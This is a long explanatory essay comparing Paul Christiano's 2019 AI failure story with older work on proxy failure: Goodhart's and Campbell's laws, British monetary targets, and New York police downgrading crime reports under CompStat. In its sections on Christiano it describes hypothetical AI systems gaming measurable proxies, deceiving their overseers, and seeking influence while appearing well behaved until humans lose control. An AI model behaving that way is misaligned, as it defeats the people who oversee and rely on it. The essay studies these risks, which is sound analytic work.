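# The AI proxy-optimization failure story and older critiques of metric-driven institutions

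## The 2019 story about AI and measurable goals

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their makers and users want. Researchers who work on it worry that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could do enormous harm. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on the web forum LessWrong. The essay describes a slower failure than the stereotyped picture of one powerful machine surprising its makers and taking over. In Part I, people hand more and more of society's decisions to AI systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets. The targets drift away from what anyone cared about, and people end up unable to change course. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence bring about a sudden loss of human control.

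Part I (the 2019 story, for short) will sound familiar to people who have worked under performance targets. Sociologists, economists and management scholars had already spent decades describing organizations that improve their numbers while doing their work less well. Whether Christiano's story describes the same problem in AI or a different and worse one depends on the details of his argument.

Optimization here means searching through many possible actions and keeping whichever scores best on some measure. Machine learning is a form of optimization in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers and keeps the adjustments that raise the program's score. The computer has to be able to calculate that score, but it can't calculate most of what people care about. So people pick a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, an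 exam result is a proxy for what a student has learned.

Proxy failure happens when a proxy improves while progress toward the goal behind it stalls or reverses. The software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister give an example in their foreword to Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), a study of why measurement programs fail. A company wants long-term profitability, can't easily measure its progress, and tracks productivity instead. In a bad case, productivity rises "comfortingly" while profitability declines. DeMarco and Lister had assumed that such cases were abnormal, but Austin's work convinced them that nearly any performance measure causes some of this failure, especially when it is applied to knowledge workers. A common cause in human organizations is gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal.

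### How Part I unfolds

Christiano starts with a simple example. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for an action that leads him to vote for her. Either way, the campaigner soon gets a clear result. A friend might instead want to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend has no score to go by, and so has to understand what they are doing and why it should lead to a good outcome. Data still help, but the friend needs that understanding to know what to learn from them.

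So trial and error favors goals that people can measure easily and over short periods, whatever those goals are worth. Christiano gives five pairs, and credits the sharpness of the first to Wei Dai, another participant in these debates:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
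| Raising the life satisfaction that people report | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The argument is stronger for some goals than for others. Reported crime and actual crime are both facts about a city, and a good survey of victims can narrow the gap between them. No existing survey settles whether a person is living a good life, so better statistics would help a lot with the police example but much less with the life-satisfaction one.

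People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. More search can make the results worse. Suppose a police chief considers ten ways of lowering reported crime. The chief will probably choose one that lowers actual crime. A system that searches ten million ways is far more likely to find one that leaves crime unchanged and makes victims stop calling.

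In the 2019 story, humans who think and talk about the future they want currently have real power over where society goes. As reasoning honed by trial and error grows stronger, that kind of deliberation has less influence over society's direction, and measurable goals have more. This can go badly even if people get no worse at pursuing hard-to-measure goals, because their influence depends on the relative strength of the two kinds of reasoning.

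Christiano argues that people will try to harness the new power by constructing proxies for what they care about, and that over time the proxies will diverge from the goals. His examples are ordinary institutions. Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually the profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but eventually they have no such effect and their advisors manipulate them into thinking they do. Law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation that seems to address real problems gives way to legislation that undermines the public's ability to perceive problems.

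By the end of each example, the systems have created false beliefs as well as a misleading number. The people who hold those beliefs are the same people who would have to notice the failure.

For a while people can cope by recognizing the problem, choosing better proxies and imposing restrictions case by case. Christiano thinks this stops working as the system grows more complex, because fixing the problems becomes too hard for human reasoning and people have to use trial and error for that as well. He gives no example of this step, but the police case can illustrate it. A city learns that its automated police department has been discouraging complaints, so it buys a second system to detect suppressed complaints. Someone has to score the second system, perhaps by how many of its findings human reviewers confirm, and it can then score well by producing findings that reviewers believe. The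 new objective is still a proxy, although it is one level higher and maybe has a longer time horizon.

Large-scale attempts to fix the problem then meet the combined opposition of millions of optimizers with simple goals, even if there is no conspiracy among them. A reform that would cut a company's profits is an obstacle for any system that maximizes those profits. If lobbying or a misleading campaign would remove the obstacle, the system will find that tactic with enough trial and error.

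In Christiano's account, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense of it, and populist movements push for poorly targeted reforms. Some states do slow down, and they fall behind economically and militarily. Appearing prosperous is one of the goals that the whole system optimizes. Educated elites are understandably unsure, because people do get richer for a while and one can argue in good faith about whether the long-term purposes that the AI systems serve are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano uses the phrase "going out with a whimper" for this gradual loss of human control, which continues until people can no longer influence where society is going.

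Christiano argues from plausibility and offers no data or dates. He presents both parts as the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, the narrower task of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. The story depends mostly on the repair step. If AI tools help people understand and check AI systems about as fast as those systems become more complex, people can keep fixing the proxies, and the story stops at an unpleasant but familiar stage.

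Part II drops the assumption that the systems keep pursuing the proxies. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, since doing good work is a way to gain influence. Training could therefore keep such systems without anyone noticing, and testing for good behavior might only select for systems that seem well behaved. The influence-seeking systems make themselves useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a cascade of failures from which humans cannot recover. The systems then have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano sees no "clean line" between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing it. The two scenarios can also combine, since people in Part I have already given away much of their control and Part II describes how they could quickly lose the rest.

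### What is old in the story and what is new

Near the top of the essay Christiano put a sentence in parentheses: "None of the concerns in this post are novel." He does not explain whose earlier work he had in mind. It could be earlier writing on AI risk, earlier writing on institutions, or both, and the text names no economist or sociologist. He is more specific a few paragraphs later, where he writes that machine learning will "amplify existing institutional and social dynamics" that already favor measurable goals. He also grants that in the short run the loss of control looks much like corporate lobbying, or like the principal-agent problems of human institutions. (A principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out; the trouble starts when their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent does.)

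That concession limits how much the historical cases can prove. If the early stages of Part I look like ordinary institutional failure, then a police force that fudges its figures is to be expected whether or not the story is right. Such cases are good evidence that proxies fail, but much weaker evidence about whether the failure keeps growing until nobody can correct it.

The overlap is large, and Austin described something close to Christiano's deceived investor more than twenty years earlier. The management writers Robert Kaplan and David Norton had compared a company's performance measures to the instruments in a cockpit, with the manager as pilot. Austin thought the comparison left out the people. He imagined a plane full of gremlins who work the wing flaps and the fuel flow, and who also control what the instruments show, because they fear that the pilot might replace them. Such planes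 would sometimes fly into mountainsides while the dials showed smooth progress. He reasoned that an organization, unlike a machine, consists of parts that know someone is measuring them and want to look good.

Machine learning can produce the same crash without the gremlins' fear. In Austin's account, people distort the figures because they have interests of their own and understand what the measurement is for. In Part I, a search process tries many strategies and keeps those that raise the score, so a strategy that raises it by deceiving the overseer survives, even if nothing in the system has interests of its own. A manager can sometimes appeal to an employee's honesty or pride in the work, and Austin puts a lot of faith in that kind of trust. There is no obvious equivalent for a search process, short of solving alignment.

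The most straightforward thing AI adds is a larger number of strategies. A department head who wants better figures knows a few tricks, mostly ones colleagues already use, and some are embarrassing or illegal enough to put people off. A machine search covers far more strategies, and it avoids the shameful ones only if someone has thought to penalize them.

Christiano's claim about human reasoning goes further than the older critiques. In the older cases, the people who game a measure and the people who check it are about equally clever, so a journalist, an auditor or a clerk can work out what happened, often by asking someone. Most of the older scandals came to light this way. That stops working in the world described at the end of Part I, where the strategies are too complicated for any person to follow.

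The largest difference between Christiano's scenario and the older institutional failures is permanence. A government can abolish a bad target, though it may take years and officials may replace it with another bad one. Christiano describes lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse. No study of a hospital or a ministry can test that directly, because people outside those institutions could still step in. The older record is still useful for studying repair, because it can show how quickly people notice a failing proxy, what they try next, and whether the second attempt goes better than the first.

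### The older critics, from Merton to Muller

The sociologist Robert Merton gave an early account of the problem in 1940, in "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality." An organization trains its officials to follow rules reliably, and the officials come to treat the rules as ends in themselves. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the voyage had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, though he had spent the time on an American ship, serving an American expedition. The officials were sincere, and the case involves no numerical measure or gaming, so Merton's argument is related to the later critiques but isn't quite one of them.

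James Martin's summary of V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, lists cases in which numerical performance measures distorted people's work. A public employment service judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed through them and placed very few applicants. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so toward the end of each month they picked quick cases and left more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs.

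Ridgway also looked at the obvious remedy, measuring more things. With several separate measures, each person has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A weighted composite score removes the guesswork, but when the Air Force used one, it lowered morale, created antagonism between crews and distorted communication. So by the 1950s people had already tried improving the proxies, which Christiano expects to work for a while, and had run into trouble. According to the Psych Safety site's entry on *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway drew on earlier studies of Soviet central planning, where investigators had decided by 1940 that a single measure could not show how well a firm was doing.

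The title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B," summarizes its argument. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors sensibly concentrate on publishing. Kerr blames whoever designed the rewards and lists a fascination with objective criteria as one cause. Of the older critics, he probably comes closest to the way alignment researchers talk about a badly chosen training objective.

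In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern describes a problem less like a design error. She writes about the "audit explosion," the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. In higher education, auditors examined the institution's arrangements for educating students more than the education itself. Audit, she writes, "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits." Her paper and Part I both describe this runaway quality, but she explains it through culture, and she treats universities as one of the places where such practices began as well as a place that suffers from them. The paper is also the source of the popular wording of Goodhart's law, the rule that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

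The historian Jerry Muller gathered much of this into *The Tyranny of Metrics* in 2018. He criticizes "metric fixation," which Knowledge at Wharton described as a combination of two beliefs: that standardized numbers can and should replace judgment acquired through experience, and that rewards and penalties tied to those numbers motivate people best. In an earlier essay for The American Interest, *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), Muller agreed that it is useful to know which hospitals have the most infections and which airlines arrive on time. Easy successes like these seem to prove the method, and people then extend it to things that nobody can quantify. He thought the danger grew with the scale of what people measure and with the organizational distance between those who measure and those who do the work. Christiano's story follows a similar course, since its world does get richer before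 it goes wrong.

Muller advises letting practitioners use data to improve their own work, and being much more careful about giving it to outsiders who reward and punish. Austin gives a reason to doubt that these uses will stay separate. A manager can later use the same figure for either purpose. Employees know this, and unless they trust their managers more than usual, they will prepare for the figure to be used against them.

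## British money targets and Goodhart's law

Ridgway, Kerr and Muller wrote mostly about organizations that measure their own staff, but Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and the proxy was the quantity of money in Britain, which the Bank hoped would help it control inflation.

A central bank can't set inflation directly. It can change interest rates, but the effect on prices takes a long time and is hard to predict. It helps to have something in between, a quantity that responds to interest rates fairly soon and moves with incomes and prices. Economists call this an intermediate target. The Bank had two main candidates. M1 consisted of cash and current accounts, the money people keep on hand to spend. M3 also included deposits that earn interest, among them the very large sums that companies place with banks. (Most of the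 later targets used sterling M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies. The difference matters little here.)

### What the Bank expected from M3

By the end of the 1960s the Bank's economists had enough data to study money statistically. John Fforde, a senior Bank official, recalled in *Setting monetary objectives* (1982) that M3 seemed to have a reliable relationship with incomes. It also seemed to respond to interest rates strongly enough that the Bank could control it without raising rates to intolerable levels. The second finding was especially welcome because the alternative was to keep putting ceilings on bank lending, which hardly anyone liked.

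Graham Hacche, one of the Bank's economists, set out the equations in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). The amount of money people want to hold, M\*, depends on their real income Y, the price level P and the interest rate r:

log M\* = a₀ + a₁ log Y + a₂ log P + a₃ log(1 + r)

Actual holdings then move a fixed share of the way toward desired holdings each quarter, about a third for M3. The economists estimated the coefficients from data for 1963 to 1971. An earlier Bank paper had concluded that equations of this kind were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy."

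In September 1971 the Bank introduced reforms called Competition and Credit Control. The Bank dropped the lending ceilings, and the big high-street banks gave up their agreement to pay depositors two percentage points less than the Bank's own rate. They started bidding for large deposits and issuing tradable receipts for them, called certificates of deposit.

Hacche then checked the old equations against the next ten quarters. M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75%, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for companies was off by more than 11% in its worst quarter. The M1 equation did much better, with only two errors more than twice its standard error.

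The pattern of errors suggests that the banks were responsible. They had begun to compete for deposits that M1 excludes, and companies held a lot of these deposits. Some commentators argued instead that the economy had more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replied that companies with unwanted money would hardly have kept borrowing so heavily, and that the surplus should have shown up in M1 too.

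Hacche tried to repair the equation by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit. This improved the results, but Hacche warned that 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to the future. Anthony Hotson, who joined the Bank as a junior economist later in the decade, describes the attempts that followed in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010). In 1977 two colleagues reported internally that they could find no simple equation for M3. The economists then built a larger model, with "a touching faith that improved econometric techniques would save the day," but another round of banking changes in the early 1980s made that model unreliable too. The Bank's most robust money equation, which nobody was using to try to control the economy, predicted the demand for banknotes, and its printing works used it to decide how many to print.

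### The remark of 1975

Goodhart gave two papers at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year. There he proposed "Goodhart's Law", which holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." In a later account, *Goodhart's law*, reposted online in 2018, he describes it as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. He had noticed that money relationships were breaking down in many countries, and that the breakdown was usually worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had targeted.

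The timing is a little awkward for this account. According to Hotson, West Germany published the first of these targets in late 1974, and Britain published none until July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. (The Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973.) The great failure of the M3 equation came before the published targets and followed a reform of the banks. The law still fits, though less directly than people usually suppose. The Bank gave up lending ceilings partly because M3 seemed to respond so well to interest rates, but M3 had done so while the ceilings were in force.

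The American economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument, known as the Lucas critique, at about the same time. An equation fitted to past data describes how people behaved under the policies of that period. When the policy changes, people have reason to behave differently, and the equation stops working. For example, companies kept only modest sums in interest-bearing bank deposits in the 1960s because a cartel held deposit rates down. An equation fitted to those years treats this as how companies behave in general, when it describes only how they behaved under the cartel.

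Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat broader, because it also covers the authorities' own behavior. Officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may adjust what they do or ignore people who manipulate the figure.

Most people know the law in Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin a year earlier and its popularity to Strathern. Goodhart's version concerns a relationship between two quantities, such as M3 and incomes, which fails when somebody uses it for control, even if nobody receives a score or a reward. Strathern's concerns the measure itself and fits an examined university or a ranked hospital better. M3 remained a good count of bank deposits throughout,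 but the Bank could no longer infer much about inflation from it. Goodhart also wrote "will tend to," which leaves room for a relationship that weakens but remains useful.

### What happened to the targets

Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor, announced a 12% target for the growth of M3 in July 1976, during a collapse of confidence in the pound. He gave a range of 9–13% in December, and a range of 8–12% applied from April 1978. Hotson stresses that no equation connected these numbers to inflation. Officials relied on an accounting identity:

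growth in M3 = government borrowing − government bonds sold outside the banks + bank lending + money from abroad

Anyone who wanted the government to borrow more therefore had to say what would happen to M3. Hotson calls the system "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies." Goodhart supported it. He argued inside the Bank that politicians almost always wanted to delay raising interest rates, and that a public target might counteract this. This was consistent with his distrust of the statistics, since a target can discipline a government even if it doesn't predict anything.

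Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, gave M3 a much larger role. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* of 1980 set a target range of 7–11% for M3 growth in 1980–81, falling to about 6% by 1983–84, and presented this as the way to reduce inflation. M1 was the better choice on the evidence. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a chapter on the economic policy of those years, M1's relationship with incomes had survived the 1970s, while the relationship between sterling M3 and inflation had not. In his budget speech, the chancellor told Parliament that the government was keeping M3 because of its close links with public spending and borrowing, and he set a new range of 6–10% (Hansard, 1981).

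M3 grew by 17.9% in 1980–81 and 14.7% in 1981–82, according to Treasury figures in Hansard (1991). Growth fell to 8.0% in 1983–84, just within the government's 4–8% plan for that year, then rose to 18.8% in 1986–87. The 1987 budget set no formal target for M3 or any other broad measure of money, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1987).

Meanwhile inflation fell from about 17% in 1979–80 to about 4% in 1984–85. This is close to the reverse of the usual proxy failure, such as that of the police chief in the 2019 story, who has excellent figures and a frightened city. Thatcher's ministers were getting the lower inflation they wanted despite terrible money-supply figures, though it took a deep recession. In July 1980, three months after announcing the strategy, they cut interest rates even though M3 was growing too fast. A government that trusted M3 completely would have raised rates further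 during the recession.

### Four ways for a proxy to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law. British monetary policy provides an example of each.

In the *regressional* form, choosing whatever scores best also means selecting for luck. Goodhart recalled that each country tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest record. If a central bank compares five measures over eight years, the one with the best record is probably steadier than the others, but that record probably also overstates how steady it is. Some disappointment will follow even if nobody reacts to the choice. This may partly explain Goodhart's 1975 observation that the chosen measures did worst. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

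The *extremal* form appears when the proxy reaches values outside the range in which people studied it, where the old relationship may not hold. A company normally pays more to borrow from a bank than it earns by depositing money there, so it borrows only when it has a use for the money. At several points in 1972 and 1973, money-market rates rose so sharply that the best corporate customers could borrow from a bank, put the money back on deposit and make a profit. Bankers called this round-tripping. It increased M3 without financing any spending, and it did not show up in data from calmer years.

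In the *causal* form, policymakers move the proxy in a way that has little or no effect on the goal. The accounting identity made this easy. In the early 1980s the government sold the public more bonds than it needed to cover its borrowing. Buyers paid from their bank deposits, which reduced M3. But someone who swaps a deposit for a government bond is about as rich as before, so the effect on spending, and therefore on prices, was probably much smaller than the effect on M3.

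The *adversarial* form involves other people with goals of their own. In December 1973 the Bank introduced a control nicknamed the corset, which penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, mentions his own part in devising it. Banks and their customers learned to arrange loans that stayed off the banks' books. After Britain abolished its exchange controls in 1979, they could also do the business abroad. M3 looked smaller while borrowing continued, and Fforde wrote of "cosmetic" manipulation of the target. When the government scrapped the corset in the summer of 1980, the business came back to British banks and inflated M3 for some months, which was bad timing for a strategy launched that spring.

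### How much selection still helps

The regressional form allows some exact arithmetic. Let the measure M equal the goal G plus an error, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and the same variance. Suppose somebody picks a case with M = 4. The goal and the error have identical distributions and add up to 4, so neither can expect a larger share than the other. The expected value of G is 2. For unequal variances the rule is:

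expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

The expected G is 3.2 if the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, and 1 if it is three times the goal's. Selection helps in all of these cases, though less than it appears to, and a higher M always means a higher expected G. These cases don't justify the more pessimistic readings of Goodhart's law.

The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values turn up. Under a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast. Under a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, they become rare slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several combinations. In one of them the goal lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the error follows a power law. The following values come from their formulas, with the settings they use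 for their plots:

| Lowest score accepted | Share of cases that reach it | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 190 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 45 million | 0.52 |

Selection works very well when it is moderate but loses nearly all of the gain when it is extreme. A perfect case (G = 1) is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one (G = 0) to score at least 2, but only about 1.3 times as likely to score at least 11, because almost every score that high results from a rare, large error. A search through a couple of hundred options would end up near the second row. A search through ten million, like that of the imaginary police system that looks for ways to lower reported crime, would end up between the last two rows. The measure would pass any ordinary test, because its correlation with the goal across all cases is about 0.999.

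El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization of the measure stops helping the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. The table shows a strong case, in which optimizing further gives a worse result than stopping earlier, although the expected goal never drops below the 0.50 that a random pick would give. The danger also disappears if the goal has the heavier tail, because then an extreme score usually comes from an extremely good case. Nobody knows which kind of tail most real proxies have. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors, but they admit this is speculative.

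All of this assumes that the error has nothing to do with the goal. That is a strange assumption for an institution, where the people doing worst often have the most reason to improve their figures. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it. When everything is normal, their formula is:

expected G ≈ M × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if bad cases tend to get errors that raise their scores. With equal variances and no covariance, the multiplier is one half again. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which ensures that a higher score still means a higher expected goal. Without this requirement, the relationship can reverse, even when there are no heavy tails. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. A case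 with M = 4 then has an expected G of −1, and picking high scorers is worse than picking at random.

They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which very large errors occur mostly with very low values of the goal. As the required score rises, the goal's expected value falls to its minimum, and in this example it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. They reserve "strong" for outcomes like this one. By their definitions the case in the table is only weak, so the two papers use the labels differently.

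A proxy can also fail by leaving out some of what matters, even if it contains no error. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), examines a model of this by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose people care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, can have any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and maximize happiness alone because they can measure it. They end up with happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. Their total falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if they started with 2 of each.

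Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing such a proxy drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level, provided that resources are limited and increasing any one thing always uses more of them. Neth accepts this but objects to the conclusion that people must end up worse off, because that depends on where they started and how low the neglected things can go. The objection is right, and it is another reason to ask what a bad proxy replaced before condemning it.

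### What alignment researchers already had

Alignment researchers knew much of this before Christiano's essay appeared in March 2019. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, and first posted the four forms on LessWrong at the end of December 2017. His paper with Manheim followed in March 2018. They wrote that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that this makes them "especially critical" for AI. In November 2018 Manheim completed a first version of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), about designing measures for institutions. It separates Campbell's concern, that people exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that conclusions drawn from old data fail when the rules change.

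LessWrong readers had therefore already read on the same forum that optimizing a proxy harder makes it diverge from its goal, an idea named after the economist Charles Goodhart. But they had not seen it presented there as a story about a whole society losing control of its direction.

An important difference between the monetary case and that story is that inflation is easy to measure. The Bank wanted M3 as an early guide, and when M3 failed, officials could see the problem in prices, unemployment and the exchange rate. Most of the goals in Part I can't be checked against other measures like these, so a similar failure could go on for much longer.

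The British case adds a cause that better measurement would not remove. Christiano's pairs, such as reported crime and actual crime, suggest that the trouble lies in the gap between a number and the thing people care about. The Bank could have counted every deposit in Britain perfectly and still lost the statistical regularity it relied on, because banks and companies had changed what they did with deposits. They had nothing against low inflation, and company treasurers were simply taking advantage of a profitable margin.

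Goodhart recalls that companies expecting tighter lending limits in the late 1960s had good reason to draw on the overdrafts their banks had already promised them, so the prospect of a restriction could increase borrowing.

An AI system trained on records of how people behaved before it was deployed has the same problem as an equation fitted to data from the 1960s. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever they have already seen. The designers' test underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, test scores and real results have a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score, about 61,000, achieves a real result of only 986. The best version available would have achieved more than 56,000.

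## Police crime figures, school tests and Campbell's law

Police officers and teachers help produce the numbers by which their superiors judge them, so they have to care what those numbers show, unlike the company treasurers who upset the Bank of England's equations. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on how to tell whether government programs succeed, wrote about this situation in the mid-1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ..." So a crime rate that decides promotions will probably become less accurate and also make policing worse.

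Campbell's law seems to predate Goodhart's. Rodamar argued this in a 2018 article, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence." Campbell wrote his paper for a seminar in September 1974, ten months before Goodhart's remark in Sydney, although people usually cite a version from 1976. In most of Campbell's cases, the count itself is wrong because somebody has a reason to falsify it, whereas the Bank of England could trust its count of deposits.

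Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one strong example comes from Chicago. Officials there took elaborate precautions against election fraud and few with the census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anybody had used the census for political decisions until recently. If he was right, how trustworthy a statistic is depends mostly on the stakes attached to it, and security measures only partly make up for high stakes.

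Several of the examples came from the police. Some jurisdictions judged their departments by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A department could raise its rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until it had a culprit. Outsiders couldn't check, because nobody else kept a record of complaints. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. False confessions raised the clearance rate, and police presumably stopped looking for the real burglars.

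In Texarkana, private contractors who taught disadvantaged children were paid according to how much each child gained on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, they replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal of teaching.

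### CompStat and the precinct commanders

The police department in Christiano's essay first reduces complaints and later suppresses them. The closest real precedent is probably in New York City, where police commissioner William Bratton introduced CompStat in 1994. The system maps crimes by computer and compares the figures for each precinct. It concentrates on the seven crimes the department classes as major: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. At weekly meetings, senior officers question precinct commanders about crime in their areas. The Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, an essay defending the system, lists other agencies that copied the model for public health, welfare and road repairs. In a police research group's 2011 survey of its member agencies, 79% of the 166 that replied were using CompStat.

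A commander who learns at these meetings that robberies cluster around two subway stations can send officers there. But commanders also have some control over the figures. In Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012), the criminologist John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, says that after a meeting full of shouting about crime numbers, "you get the hint and then you do what you can."

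Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, quote retired officers on how police downgraded crime reports. A theft counts as grand larceny only above a certain value, so an officer could write down a lower one. An officer could also record the stolen item as lost property. A commander might "suggest" that a burglary was really a criminal trespass. One officer recalled a clear robbery being recorded as a larceny and an assault, two misdemeanors that don't count as major crimes. Somebody explained that the change made no difference because the victim couldn't identify the robber.

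Officers could also avoid writing a report at all. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims unwilling to return to the station house. Unlike a downgraded crime, an unrecorded complaint leaves no report for an auditor to reread, a gap Campbell had pointed out.

The figures affected policing as well as record-keeping. Eterno and Silverman have argued that CompStat put officers under enormous pressure to produce stops, summonses and arrests, and that this pressure led to illegal quotas.

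### What retired officers reported

In 2010 Eterno and Silverman released a survey in which dozens of retired police officials complained that pressure from above had caused widespread manipulation of crime figures. A larger survey followed in March 2012. With Arvind Verma, they emailed 4,069 retired New York officers of all ranks and received 1,962 replies (48%). They dropped people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement date, which left 1,770. All of them had signed up for a department database of retirees willing to help in an emergency, so they were hardly malcontents.

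Survey respondents reported whether they had "personal knowledge" of any case in which somebody changed a crime report to make the numbers look better. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how much managers pressured precinct staff to do various things.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of at least one changed report | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more cases | 15% | 13% | 28% |
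| Pressure to reduce major crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade major crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

The department had a problem with doctored reports before CompStat. Nearly a third of the officers who left before 1994 knew of them, and the share was only slightly higher among those who left in CompStat's first years, when managers pressed harder for accurate reports as well as for less crime. Eterno and colleagues put most of the blame on the later period under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, when the pressure for accuracy fell and the pressure to downgrade crimes rose.

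Differences in exposure and recall could explain part of the jump. Officers who had retired in 1994 or later were instructed to answer only about 1994 onward, so someone who retired in 1996 had about two years to come across a doctored report, while someone who retired in 2010 had about sixteen. Officers who left in the 1980s also had to recall events from more than twenty years earlier. The unequal periods should distort the ratings of pressure less, and those ratings rise too, so the trend is probably real but smaller than it looks.

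The survey also can't show how many crimes were missing from the police figures. It counts officers who knew of a case, some perhaps at second hand, and a thousand officers could know about the same notorious precinct.

### How wrong the New York figures were

The department had auditors throughout this period. According to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*, they arrived unannounced at each precinct twice a year, pulled 300 complaints, compared the handwritten reports with the official records and phoned some of the victims. A second unit used the department's computer system to check whether the officer's written account of an incident matched the crime on the form. Two academics, Smith and Purtell, studied these controls and approved of them, but they did not watch the auditors draw a sample or test whether the sampling was accurate. Mark Pomerantz,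 who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, asked to see the crime reports. The department refused, the mayor backed the department, and Pomerantz resigned.

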